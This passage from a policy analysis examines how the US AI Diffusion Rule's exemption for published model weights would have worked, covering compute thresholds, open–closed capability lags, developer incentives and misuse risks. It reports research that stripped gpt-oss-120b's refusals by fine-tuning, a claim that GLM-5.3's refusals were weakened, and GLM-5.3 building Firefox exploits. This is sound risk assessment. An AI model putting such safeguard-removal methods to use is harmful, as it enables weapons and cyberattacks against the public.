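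Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold tied to the largest training run instead of the best open model. If a regulator covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest run, the median forecast was a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, whereas a fixed threshold would cover more models each year than the last. BIS had hoped that open releases would offset some of that growth for developers of closed models, but the evidence to late 2026 suggests they would have offset none of it.

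### How far open models trailed closed ones

Open models used too little computation to move the threshold, but their capabilities stayed only months behind those of closed models. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged three months since January 2023, or about seven points on its index. In May 2026 it estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, or eight points, with a 90% confidence interval of seven to eleven points.

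To calculate the lag for each day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model overall had not been significantly better. The lag was the time since that date. To decide what counted as significantly better, Epoch resampled its benchmark data many times and recalculated the scores. It treated an open model as having caught up if the model scored higher than the leading model in at least 5% of the samples.

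That is a generous standard. When Epoch required the open model to score higher outright, the average lag in 2026 rose from four months to six. The gap in points suggests a similar lag, since eight points at 14 points a year is about seven months. Epoch also notes that even these figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks that developers cannot prepare for, and closed developers don't always release their best models.

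Other general measurements fall in the same range. CAISI found GLM-5.2, from June 2026, similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and found that a closed model had first reached GLM-5.2's score 3.4 months earlier.

Open models' lag behind closed ones has varied widely over time. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open developers took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, with Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, but R1 did not fully catch up with it.

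Tests of cyberattack skills are more informative than general scores about the dangers BIS had in mind. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis of this kind, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It put open models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

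AISI ran two kinds of test. The first had 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak cryptography, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. The second test required a model to carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network, in 32 steps that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model when Anthropic released it.

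AISI regarded the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests, and said its setup probably understated the open models' capabilities slightly. Its simulated networks also lacked active defenders. More importantly, the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. The narrowing gap therefore did not show how long open developers would take to match those two models.

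Newer measurements suggest that the gap has not narrowed further. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag on cyber capabilities at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. In September, its test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly had shown a lag of about seven months. These tests differ too much from AISI's to show that the gap had widened, but open models were clearly not about to catch up.

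### What a capability test would have done instead

The trade lawyers at Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg and many others took the rule to set a capability test, under which a closed model would no longer be controlled once an open model matched it. If open models trailed closed ones by a few months, the controls on a closed model would seem to last a few months.

In practice the control would have lasted somewhat longer than Epoch's lag, because Epoch counts from the last day that a given level of capability was still the best available, not from the day a closed model first reached it. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and no closed model beat the 151.4 that Kimi K2.6 would later score until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. When Moonshot released K2.6 on 20 April 2026, the lag by Epoch's stricter method was therefore five months, but GPT-5 had been on sale for more than eight.

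Even eight months is short for an export control, and a company might have found it easier to delay a foreign deal than to apply for a licence. But eight months is long compared with the time a closed model stays ahead. No model since GPT-4, which led Epoch's index for about a year, has led for much more than three months. A capability test would have kept a model under control well after competing models had surpassed it.

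Grok 4 scored 147.1 in July 2025, and Kimi K2.5 scored 148.4 the following January. The difference is well within the margin of error, but taken at face value it would have ended a capability-based control on Grok 4 after six and a half months. Under Note 2, the control would have continued until N rose above the roughly 5 × 10^26 operations xAI had used for Grok 4, about 86 times as many as Moonshot used for K2.5. xAI would still have needed a licence or an exception to send Grok 4's weights abroad, even though anyone could have downloaded a model at least as good.

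GPT-5 is the opposite case. If Epoch's estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 is right, OpenAI could have exported the model's weights freely from the day of release, when no open model came within four points of it. A test based only on capability would have controlled GPT-5 for eight months. So in these two cases, the rule would have controlled the model that others could soon replace instead of the one that was well ahead.

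A capability test would also have failed if officials had relied on general benchmarks. K3 nearly matched the leading closed models on popular tests but remained far behind them at cyberattacks. Officials using general scores could therefore have exempted a closed model from the rule even though no open model yet had its most dangerous abilities.

By then, open models were themselves becoming dangerous. In late October 2026, Epoch's researchers reported using GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. The January 2025 rule would still have required no licence to publish such a model.

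## Whether the design rewarded open release

The design rewarded open release, because a developer that trained a closed model above the threshold could have escaped the licence requirement and the storage conditions by publishing the weights. For most developers, though, the reward was probably too small to matter. An American company could already send weights to its own data centres abroad and sell access to foreign customers, while publishing would have let anyone else sell the same model. A company headquartered outside the listed countries would have benefited more from the exemption, if it could have trained such a model at all. There is no public record of a developer releasing weights because of the rule, which BIS abandoned two days before the compliance date.

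### What an American developer would have saved

Let E be the profit a developer expects from keeping a model closed, O the benefit it expects from publishing, and C the cost of complying with the rule. Without the rule, the developer publishes if O is greater than E. With it, the developer publishes if O is greater than E − C. The rule therefore changes the decision only if

E − C < O < E

so the developer must already have been within C of publishing. If a company expects $5 billion from a closed model and $1 billion in indirect benefits from an open one, compliance would have to cost more than $4 billion before the exemption made publishing worthwhile.

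For an American company, C would have been modest. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), a commentary published the day BIS released the rule, judged the requirements for weights less burdensome than leaked drafts had suggested. The licence exception covered the company's own foreign data centres, and the owner of a valuable closed model would want to protect it from theft anyway. Some paperwork would have remained. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, advised companies to start setting up the procedures they would need to get licences or qualify for exceptions.

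The company would also have lost customers who insisted on holding the weights themselves. An Indian ministry, for example, might refuse to send its documents to anyone else's servers, and BIS had said it would reject almost every licence application for such a recipient. But most customers don't need the weights. The company could have run the model in its own data centre in India and sold access there, because the rule did not restrict access through an API.

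Publishing would usually have cost far more. Once weights are public, any company with servers can sell access to the model. These hosts range from Amazon and Microsoft to small specialists, and competition among them pushes prices towards the cost of computing, according to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank. Unlike the other hosts, the developer still has to recover what it spent on training.

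A developer could have reduced this loss by selling exclusive access for, say, a year and publishing the weights once a newer model had taken most of the customers. E would have been small by then, so even a modest C might have outweighed it, and the exemption probably had its best chance of working here. But according to the Manhattan Institute, the leading American laboratories do not publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. The institute is an advocate, but its account of their motives fits their behaviour. It proposes a much larger reward than relief from a licence. Laboratories would get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, and in return would publish capable models on a regular schedule.

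A company slightly above the base threshold also had an easier way to avoid the control than releasing its model's weights. It could have cut a training run from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to 9.9 × 10^25 and kept the weights private. On the rough conversion used earlier, in which each extra point on Epoch AI's index takes 20% more operations, the cut would have lowered the model's score by about one point.

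A developer's choice between open and closed release would have been different if the government had restricted access to models as well as their weights. The government briefly restricted access in June 2026, by a letter to one company. According to the German broadcaster DW, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. S&P Global (2026) reports that the letter arrived shortly after the models' release and that, according to the head of BIS, it needed no review by other agencies. Such an order could cut off a closed developer's foreign customers almost overnight, but nobody can recall weights that have already been published.

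Anthropic did not respond by publishing the model's weights. Commerce lifted the restrictions after the company agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks. But Anthropic had limited an earlier Mythos model to selected partners because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities, so the company was unlikely to publish in any case. A developer more interested in open models might have chosen to publish.

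### Whether the rule gave other countries an escape hatch

The exemption was more useful to a developer headquartered outside the listed countries. Suppose an Emirati company had obtained permission to train a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips in the Gulf. It could have sent the weights to a British company under the licence exception, but not to its own subsidiary in Egypt or a customer in Brazil. It could have served both over the internet from home, if they accepted that. Publishing the weights would have let it reach all of them without asking BIS.

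*The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that this difference would help China. American export controls would reach an advanced model trained on American hardware unless its developer published the weights, so countries outside the listed group would turn to open development as an "escape hatch". Since China contributed most to open models, it would end up leading the alternative those countries built on, which the rule was meant to prevent.

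Publishing a model's weights removed a licence requirement only if the model was above the threshold. A smaller model needed no licence under 4E091, published or not, so the rule gave its developer no reason to publish. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a thirtieth of the compute set as the base threshold. A company in Malaysia or India that followed DeepSeek's methods could have kept its weights closed and exported them freely.

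CSIS itself doubted that countries outside the listed group could use the escape hatch, because they would probably lack the computing power to train above 10^26 operations at home. But its own figures suggest that this was not a firm barrier. CSIS put each country's allocation through 2027 at the equivalent of 49,901 Nvidia H100 chips. At a third of 10^15 operations a second per chip, the working speed implied by DeepSeek's figures, that many chips would reach 10^26 operations in about ten weeks, and half of them would do so in less than five months. An approved national company could have had about 100,000 chips by the end of 2025. Few countries had nearly this many in January 2025, and buyers would have divided the allocation among many uses, but a government determined to train one very large model could probably have done it.

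Getting permission to train would have been harder. CSIS pointed out that a company renting chips could not prove before training that it would publish the model. If it decided not to, the cloud company would have helped produce a controlled model. A cautious cloud company might have refused the job.

Companies that imported chips under the licence exception promised not to rent them to companies based elsewhere for training 4E091 models. Even if a customer sincerely promised to publish its model, the importer might still have been barred from renting chips to that customer. A model stays closed until somebody publishes it, so a model in a large training run would have met the description in 4E091 as soon as the run passed the threshold, whatever the customer planned to do afterwards.

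The customer might have avoided this by publishing unfinished versions during training. It could publish the weights at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just below the base threshold, then privately train the published model for up to 2.5 × 10^25 more operations before 4E091 applied. After publishing again, it could add another 25% of the new total. If the 25% refers to the published model's own training, the customer would have to publish four unfinished versions to reach 2 × 10^26 operations without holding a controlled model.

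The cloud company could check each release before continuing the training, so it would not have to trust a promise about the final release. But the customer's competitors could download each version and finish the training themselves, which would discourage most commercial developers. A government that wanted a national model mainly for prestige or independence might not have minded this.

CSIS's claim about China depended more on the chip limits than on the exemption. CSIS expected developers with few chips to concentrate on efficient open models, with China as a "provider of last resort" whose models they could build on. An Indian start-up that could not buy enough chips would have had a reason to download Qwen even if BIS had controlled published weights, because BIS had no practical way to stop Alibaba from publishing Qwen in China. Such a control would mainly have held back American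 companies that wanted to compete with Qwen, so the exemption probably weakened China's position slightly.

There was a similar worry that customers would switch to Chinese chips, but according to the Carnegie Endowment, American officials believed that China could not export large numbers of AI chips while it was still short of them at home. That limit does not apply to models, since Alibaba can supply another million downloads without manufacturing anything.

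Events moved in the direction CSIS predicted. The Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, between February 2025 and February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2% of the text in late 2024. By April 2026, models from Chinese laboratories handled more than 45% of the weekly volume.

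Most of this growth came after BIS had dropped the rule, so the rule cannot have been necessary for it. CSIS had thought the Trump administration more likely than not to keep and expand the rule. The institute attributes the popularity of Chinese models largely to price. Their licences are also more permissive. Among releases with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of Chinese models used one of two very permissive standard licences, compared with 29% of American models. Enforcing the rule might have sent even more developers to Chinese models, but there is no comparison to test that.

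### Who would have gained from a higher threshold

The moving threshold gave a developer little incentive to publish its model's weights. Suppose a company releases a model that raises the threshold from 10^26 operations to 3 × 10^26, and three competitors have closed models trained with 2 × 10^26. If each competitor avoids $50 million in compliance costs and lost sales, the release is worth $150 million to them. The releasing company saves nothing from the higher threshold, because publishing the weights had already exempted them. It also bears the whole cost of giving the model away, so every closed developer would have preferred that another company publish instead.

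A company with both open and closed models could have gained some of the benefit. If its secret methods were three times as efficient as the published ones, it could have trained an open model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations that an outsider would need 3.3 × 10^26 to match. If that open model was the best one published, the company's closed model, trained with 3.2 × 10^26 operations, would have become exempt despite having nearly three times as much training.

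Even then, releasing a model openly would rarely have been worthwhile. To avoid licences that it mostly didn't need, the company would have had to publish the best open model in the world, compete with it for customers, and free its rivals' closed models from the controls along with its own. It could instead have waited for a Chinese release to raise the threshold, without giving anything up.

A foreign government could in principle have loosened the American control by paying for an open model, perhaps so that its companies could receive closed American weights or rent chips for larger training runs. But by the estimates for 2026, the open model would have had to be better than GPT-5.5 Pro, then among the best closed models. Most of the closed models that became exempt from the control would have been worse than the open one, so the government would have had little use for them.

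A developer also could not have raised the threshold merely by using more computation. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report, describes an agreement letting Moonshot use about 20,000 Nvidia chips. If the chips ran at the speed assumed above, Moonshot could reach 10^26 operations in about six months, or sooner with newer chips. But if others could match the finished model with 2 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would not have changed.

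Training an open model to do well on the chosen benchmarks would have been a cheaper way to influence the threshold. Each point added to the aggregate score would have raised the estimate of the operations needed to match the model by about 20%, even if the model was no better at anything else. In June 2026 the best open model was about ten points short of raising the threshold above 10^26. Gaining ten points by preparing for tests would be hard because the index combines many of them, but a gain of two or three points could have mattered if an open model was already close to the threshold.

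Note 2 also had no exception for developers that had broken American rules. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips and improperly distilling American models. If those accusations were true and one of its models had been good enough, Moonshot could have evaded American export controls and then loosened one of them by publishing the model's weights.

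All of this assumes that officials would have estimated the threshold with current methods. If they had ignored improvements made since January 2025, R1 might have raised the threshold above 10^26 by May 2025. That would have been substantial foreign influence, but it would have come from a release DeepSeek had planned before the rule existed.

### Why developers published or withheld weights

When DeepSeek previewed its first reasoning model in November 2024, it said it would release open weights later. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in an interview that July that the advantage a company gained from secrecy was temporary, and that he valued openness for the respect it earned and the engineers it attracted. DeepSeek would have had these reasons to publish R1 even without an American rule.

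American developers also gave commercial and political reasons. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that Meta could afford to publish its Llama models because selling access to models was not its business. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published because more powerful systems would raise new safety concerns. By then BIS had announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the change in tone is weak evidence of the exemption's effect.

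OpenAI's case is closer in time to the rule. On 31 January 2025, just over two weeks after BIS issued it, a member of the public asked Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, whether OpenAI would consider releasing some weights. Altman said he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history and needed a different open-source strategy. He did not mention export controls. R1 had come out eleven days earlier. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b that August, it presented open models as a way to reach emerging markets and organisations that could not easily use its closed ones.

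No developer appears to have publicly attributed a release to the rule. This is weak evidence that the rule prompted no releases, because companies seldom credit a regulation for a popular decision and had only four months to respond to this one. Better evidence is that none of the leading open models whose training operations Epoch AI has estimated came close to the base threshold. Their developers could have kept the weights closed without coming under 4E091, so publishing them would not have avoided any restrictions under the rule, even if BIS had enforced it.

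The companies most likely to have crossed 10^26 operations sold access to their models, so they had the strongest commercial reason to keep their weights closed and forgo the exemption. The Straits Times reports more generally that American developers such as OpenAI publish some models but concentrate on closed ones that they can sell, while Chinese companies have offered cheaper open models that usually trail the best American systems.

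### The testing framework of August 2026

The Trump administration later drew a similar line in a different scheme. In June 2026 the president ordered officials to set up a programme in which companies could voluntarily give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. A White House official confirmed in August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still had not published the text on 10 September.

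The evidence that open-weight models were excluded therefore comes from news reports, but several agree. CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*, a Reuters report, cites two people familiar with the discussions at a White House meeting on 4 August. The Bloomberg report in The Straits Times adds that the exclusion included Chinese open-weight models. Axios reported that the framework defined covered models as closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either condition. It also said that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after their release.

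A developer could have saved time by publishing its model's weights, since a closed model under review might have to wait 30 days. During that period, according to Axios, the company would limit employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. But the developer could also avoid the delay and these restrictions by declining to take part. A voluntary review gives a company even less reason to publish than the 2025 rule did, unless officials pressure companies that refuse.

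The exclusion also had a practical reason that did not apply in 2025. The framework depends on companies cooperating voluntarily, and a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Asking only American open developers to submit their models would have delayed them while their Chinese competitors released theirs whenever they liked. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said publicly that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI.

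Members of Congress worried about the same competition in discussing closed models. According to CNA, five Democratic senators wrote to the president on the day of the meeting to ask for a law making testing permanent for the most advanced American models. They warned that opaque, case-by-case restrictions on those models could make Chinese alternatives look cheaper and more predictable. Seven Republicans had made a similar argument against the AI Diffusion Rule in April 2025.

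The new framework has no reported counterpart to the moving threshold. A closed model may stop being state of the art if a stronger open model appears, but officials have not said they would compare the two. It is also unclear from the reports how officials would treat a model whose developer says it will publish the weights later. Such a model is still closed during the 30 days when the government would want to test it, and its developer may not yet have finally decided whether to release it.

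## Objections that the rule allowed too much

BIS wanted to control weights partly because a capable model might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, yet it exempted models whose weights are published for anyone to download. People who worry about AI misuse find this hard to accept. Most of them were writing about open-weight models in general, and no experiment has tested the rule itself, so their evidence applies to it only indirectly.

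### Weights that nobody can recall

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives the two basic reasons for concern. Nobody can reverse an open release, and users can remove an open model's safeguards more easily than a closed one's. Suppose a developer discovers a month after launch that its model gives good advice on growing a dangerous virus. The developer of a closed model can block such requests the same day and close the accounts of people who made them. If the weights are public, the developer can publish a safer version, but the people it most needs to stop will keep the old one.

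The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists the controls that a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights: identity checks on users, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people deploy it. All of these require users to reach the model through the developer. The refusals trained into the model remain, but they are a weak defence. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general tests.

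One objection is that BIS had its priorities backwards, because it restricted private transfers of model weights to a single company, even one that kept them in a guarded building, but left developers free to publish weights to everyone.

The security conditions of the licence exception don't answer the complaint, though a defender of the rule could cite them. Any model still under control had to meet these conditions before a foreign company could receive it without a licence, but a developer could have avoided them by publishing the weights. The conditions did have some value, because a thief who steals a closed model's weights can also run the model without its developer's filters.

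The objection has a different weakness. The exemption made almost no difference to the open models that existed by late 2026, since the leading ones probably fell below the base threshold anyway. Beam, which the American company Reflection published in November 2026, seems to have fallen below it too. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens with 23.4 billion weights active for each, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Reflection then ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 chips. At 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, the peak speed Reflection uses in its calculations, those chips could have added about 5.7 × 10^25 operations, and real training runs well below peak speed. Someone who wants BIS to control dangerous open models therefore has to object to the base threshold before objecting to the exemption.

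### What tests of biological capability found

OpenAI ran the most thorough public test of how dangerous an open model could become, using its own gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues played the part of an attacker who could not train such a model from scratch but had technical experts, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. After removing the model's refusals, they trained it further on biology questions, finding errors in laboratory protocols and searching the web.

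They compared the altered model mainly with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" for biological risk. OpenAI reserves that rating for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could find elsewhere. The altered model scored one point above o3 on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how and below it on OpenAI's other biology tests. The one-point lead may not mean much. In OpenAI's model card, for which the company tested a slightly different version, o3 scored higher on that test too, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives the gap as 1.2 points.

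Practical troubleshooting was harder for all the models. When asked to correct mistakes in published laboratory protocols, none reached the median expert's score of 42%. OpenAI also asked the models about procedures that scientists had written up from their own work and that could not be found online. No model reached 36.4% on those questions, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

This is fairly good evidence that publishing gpt-oss-120b did not give novices competent help with weapons, though it comes from a company that wanted to publish the model. OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 the experts had marked highly urgent. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might get further, because their training data was small and they did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had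 filtered out. They also left the rival open models unaltered, so the comparison understates what an attacker could do with those models.

Written tests may be a poor guide to what people can do at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports a randomized trial in which 153 people attempted laboratory tasks, some with language models and others with only the internet. The participants had very little experience: the two groups averaged 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale that covered skills such as pipetting and cell culture. The primary endpoint was completing the core tasks, which 5.2% of the people with models did, compared with 6.6% of those without.

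Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. The trial therefore gives no sign that the models helped people finish, but it can't rule out a large effect. By a standard calculation from those counts, the models could have cut the odds of success to a fifth or tripled them. The trial also used models from the middle of 2025. By April 2026 the best open model had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, on Epoch AI's general index, so the result is weak evidence of what a novice could do with the open models of late 2026.

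Models helped novices a great deal with computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with models answered a little over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices with ordinary internet access. (The paper's headline figure, 4.16 times as accurate, appears to be a ratio of odds.) The largest difference was on a programming task about designing DNA fragments, where novices averaged 0.778 with models and 0.167 without. But novices with models did no better on long written questions about virology.

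The two studies are compatible if models mainly help with planning and design, while beginners still fail at laboratory work because they lack practice. In that case, open weights would most increase the danger from people who already have laboratory skills, though neither study tested such people.

Government evaluators have published less on this than BIS's reasons for the rule would suggest. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) reported that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct, so a confident but useless answer could score as highly as a dangerous one. CAISI also noted that people can circumvent an open model's safeguards by running it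 on their own servers. A high refusal rate, such as the 88.9% of harmful requests that Reflection says Beam refuses or redirects, is therefore much less reassuring for an open model than low ability would be.

For biology, the 2025 results give some support to BIS's judgement that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks at the time. That support doesn't extend to models released a year later, for which nobody has published a laboratory trial.

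### No level of danger at which the exemption ended

Neither provision on published weights set a limit on how dangerous those weights could be. If somebody had published the weights of a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, 4E091 would still not have covered them. The release could also have raised the moving threshold, and so removed controls on closed models with the same ability.

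The usual reply relies on marginal risk, the measure NTIA had recommended, which counts only what a release adds to what people already have. This is the right way to judge a single release, but evaluators who use it can approve a long series of releases without asking whether the combined risk is acceptable. If they ignore any gain of less than five points on a test of dangerous skills, ten releases that each add four points will all pass, and together they will raise the best open score by 40.

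OpenAI's decision shows how quickly the comparison can change. SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, tested the altered gpt-oss-120b against DeepSeek's R1, then the most capable open model, and found that gpt-oss generally did better. Before OpenAI had finished its review, Alibaba and Moonshot published new versions of Qwen3 and Kimi K2. OpenAI tested those too, found them competitive, and concluded that its release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The marginal risk of OpenAI's model had fallen because two other companies had published first, even though the model itself was no safer than before.

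Wallace and colleagues urge developers to consider absolute risk as well, because successive open releases could reach a dangerous level "even without any clear step change improvements".

Under a purely relative standard, each of three models from the summer of 2026 would have made the next one's cyberattack skills look more ordinary. CAISI scored GLM-5.2, from June, at 21.4% and Kimi K3, from July, at 32% on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which came behind only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among the models Z.ai tested, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

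BIS could have kept the exemption and set a ceiling on it. OpenAI's "High" rating is an absolute standard because it depends on what the model enables a novice to do. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* builds on an earlier framework with "red lines" for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion and loss of control. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models carry out biological tasks on their own, suggests setting restrictions skill by skill. In every release, developers would suppress the model's ability to evade the screening of DNA orders, but they could offer vetted researchers help with designing DNA fragments or operating laboratory robots.

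A ceiling would have been hard to administer. The margins of error in Wallace and colleagues' tests were sometimes several percentage points wide, and officials would have had to decide which tests counted. But BIS accepted a similar difficulty when it tied the moving threshold to an aggregate of benchmarks, so it can't have thought the problem was impossible to solve.

A defender could also say that BIS did not need to set a ceiling in advance because it could amend the rule once open models became dangerous enough. Commerce can move fast, as it did with its letter to Anthropic in June 2026. But an amendment would come too late for the model that prompted it if the weights were already published. Officials would have to learn of the danger before the release, and BIS did not require developers to notify it of upcoming releases.

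### Software attacks with a downloaded model

The evidence on cyberattacks changed much more than the evidence on biology between 2025 and 2026. Wallace and colleagues had also trained gpt-oss-120b on 264 hacking challenges, but it improved slightly at best. Neither the trained model nor o3 could complete any of five attacks on simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, and more training on hacking did little to fix those problems.

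Less than 15 months later, Ament, Edelman and colleagues at Epoch AI reported attacks that worked on real software, the Firefox browser. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), describes how the open AI model GLM-5.3 built them. The researchers gave the model a version of Firefox to attack and access to the public code changes made since that version. GLM-5.3 identified which changes were security fixes, chose flaws that it could combine, and built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

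The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours for each. The public fixes alone were not enough for an attack, which also needed an undisclosed flaw to escape the isolated process in which Firefox runs web pages. The model found that flaw again every time. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, closed it on 27 October after the researchers reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending.

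This is stronger evidence against leaving open models uncontrolled than any of the biology results, because the software was real and anyone can download the model. But it doesn't show how well a criminal without the researchers' expertise would do. It also doesn't show that the exemption was to blame, since Z.ai is a Chinese company and probably trained GLM-5.3 with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

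Anthropic had already reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, so the skill was not new when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. But Anthropic had limited its model to selected partners, while Z.ai made GLM-5.3 available to anyone. If Anthropic's limits held, the open release allowed many more people to mount such attacks.

Anthropic objected to the release of GLM-5.3. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that in Anthropic's tests the model produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also found that it could weaken the model's refusals while preserving most of its normal abilities. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open models look dangerous, but Epoch AI's results are consistent with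 Anthropic's, so there is no good reason to dismiss the figures.

Open models are useful to defenders too. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, according to Axios. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that a bank or hospital that can't send its code and security logs to an outside company can examine them with an open model on its own machines. It couldn't do this with a closed model offered only over the internet. But attackers can run open models on their own machines too. In August 2026, researchers at the cybersecurity company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

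Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on how fast defenders can act. In the Firefox experiment, defenders had already written most of the fixes, but users were exposed because the updates had not yet reached them. Epoch AI therefore urged software makers to shorten that delay. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyberattack skills, so defenders with early access to the best closed models would have roughly that long to prepare.

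### Releases that could have weakened the control on others

Critics could also object that a careless open release might have freed other companies' closed models from control, though probably no release in 2025 or 2026 would have done so. The objection is more serious for a deliberate, hostile release, such as a foreign intelligence service stealing a leading closed model and posting its weights online.

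Even if stolen weights counted as published, posting an older model's weights would not have raised the threshold, however large its training run. By January 2026 Moonshot had matched Grok 4 with far fewer operations than xAI had used, so leaking Grok 4 then would have had no effect on the threshold. To raise it, a thief would have needed a model far ahead of every open one. If such a model had appeared online, everyone would have had access to something better than most of the closed models that the higher threshold freed from control, so loosening the control would have added little to the disaster of the leak.

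A published chatbot could have exempted a closed model trained on biological sequences. The company holding the biological model could then have sent the weights to any customer without meeting the licence exception's security and staff-vetting conditions. The argument that dangerous closed weights would at least have stayed in secure buildings therefore fails for specialised models like this one. BIS could have fixed the problem by comparing biological models only with other biological models.

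The best reply to most of the other complaints is that the United States could not control model weights alone. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when Z.ai finished GLM-5.3, it published the model's scores on hacking tests but withheld the weights for two weeks while selected security partners examined the model. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for such work, and have set no date for dropping the requirement. Z.ai made its decision in Beijing, where BIS had no practical way to overrule it.

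A control on published weights would mainly have restricted American developers, whose open models were not ahead of Chinese ones. Reflection describes Beam as competitive with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published five months earlier. Keeping Beam's weights private would have denied an attacker very little, because GLM-5.2 was already available.

However, this reply depends on whose open models are ahead. If an American company published a model well ahead of every foreign open one, as Meta probably did with Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, attackers would have no equal substitute until another developer caught up. A control could then have delayed the capability's spread by several months, but would not have prevented it. The delay might help a lot if defenders used the time.

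### Conditions that could have made open release safer

BIS could also have exempted published weights only if the developer had taken certain precautions before release. The precautions researchers have studied most are filtering the training data and making the finished model resistant to tampering.

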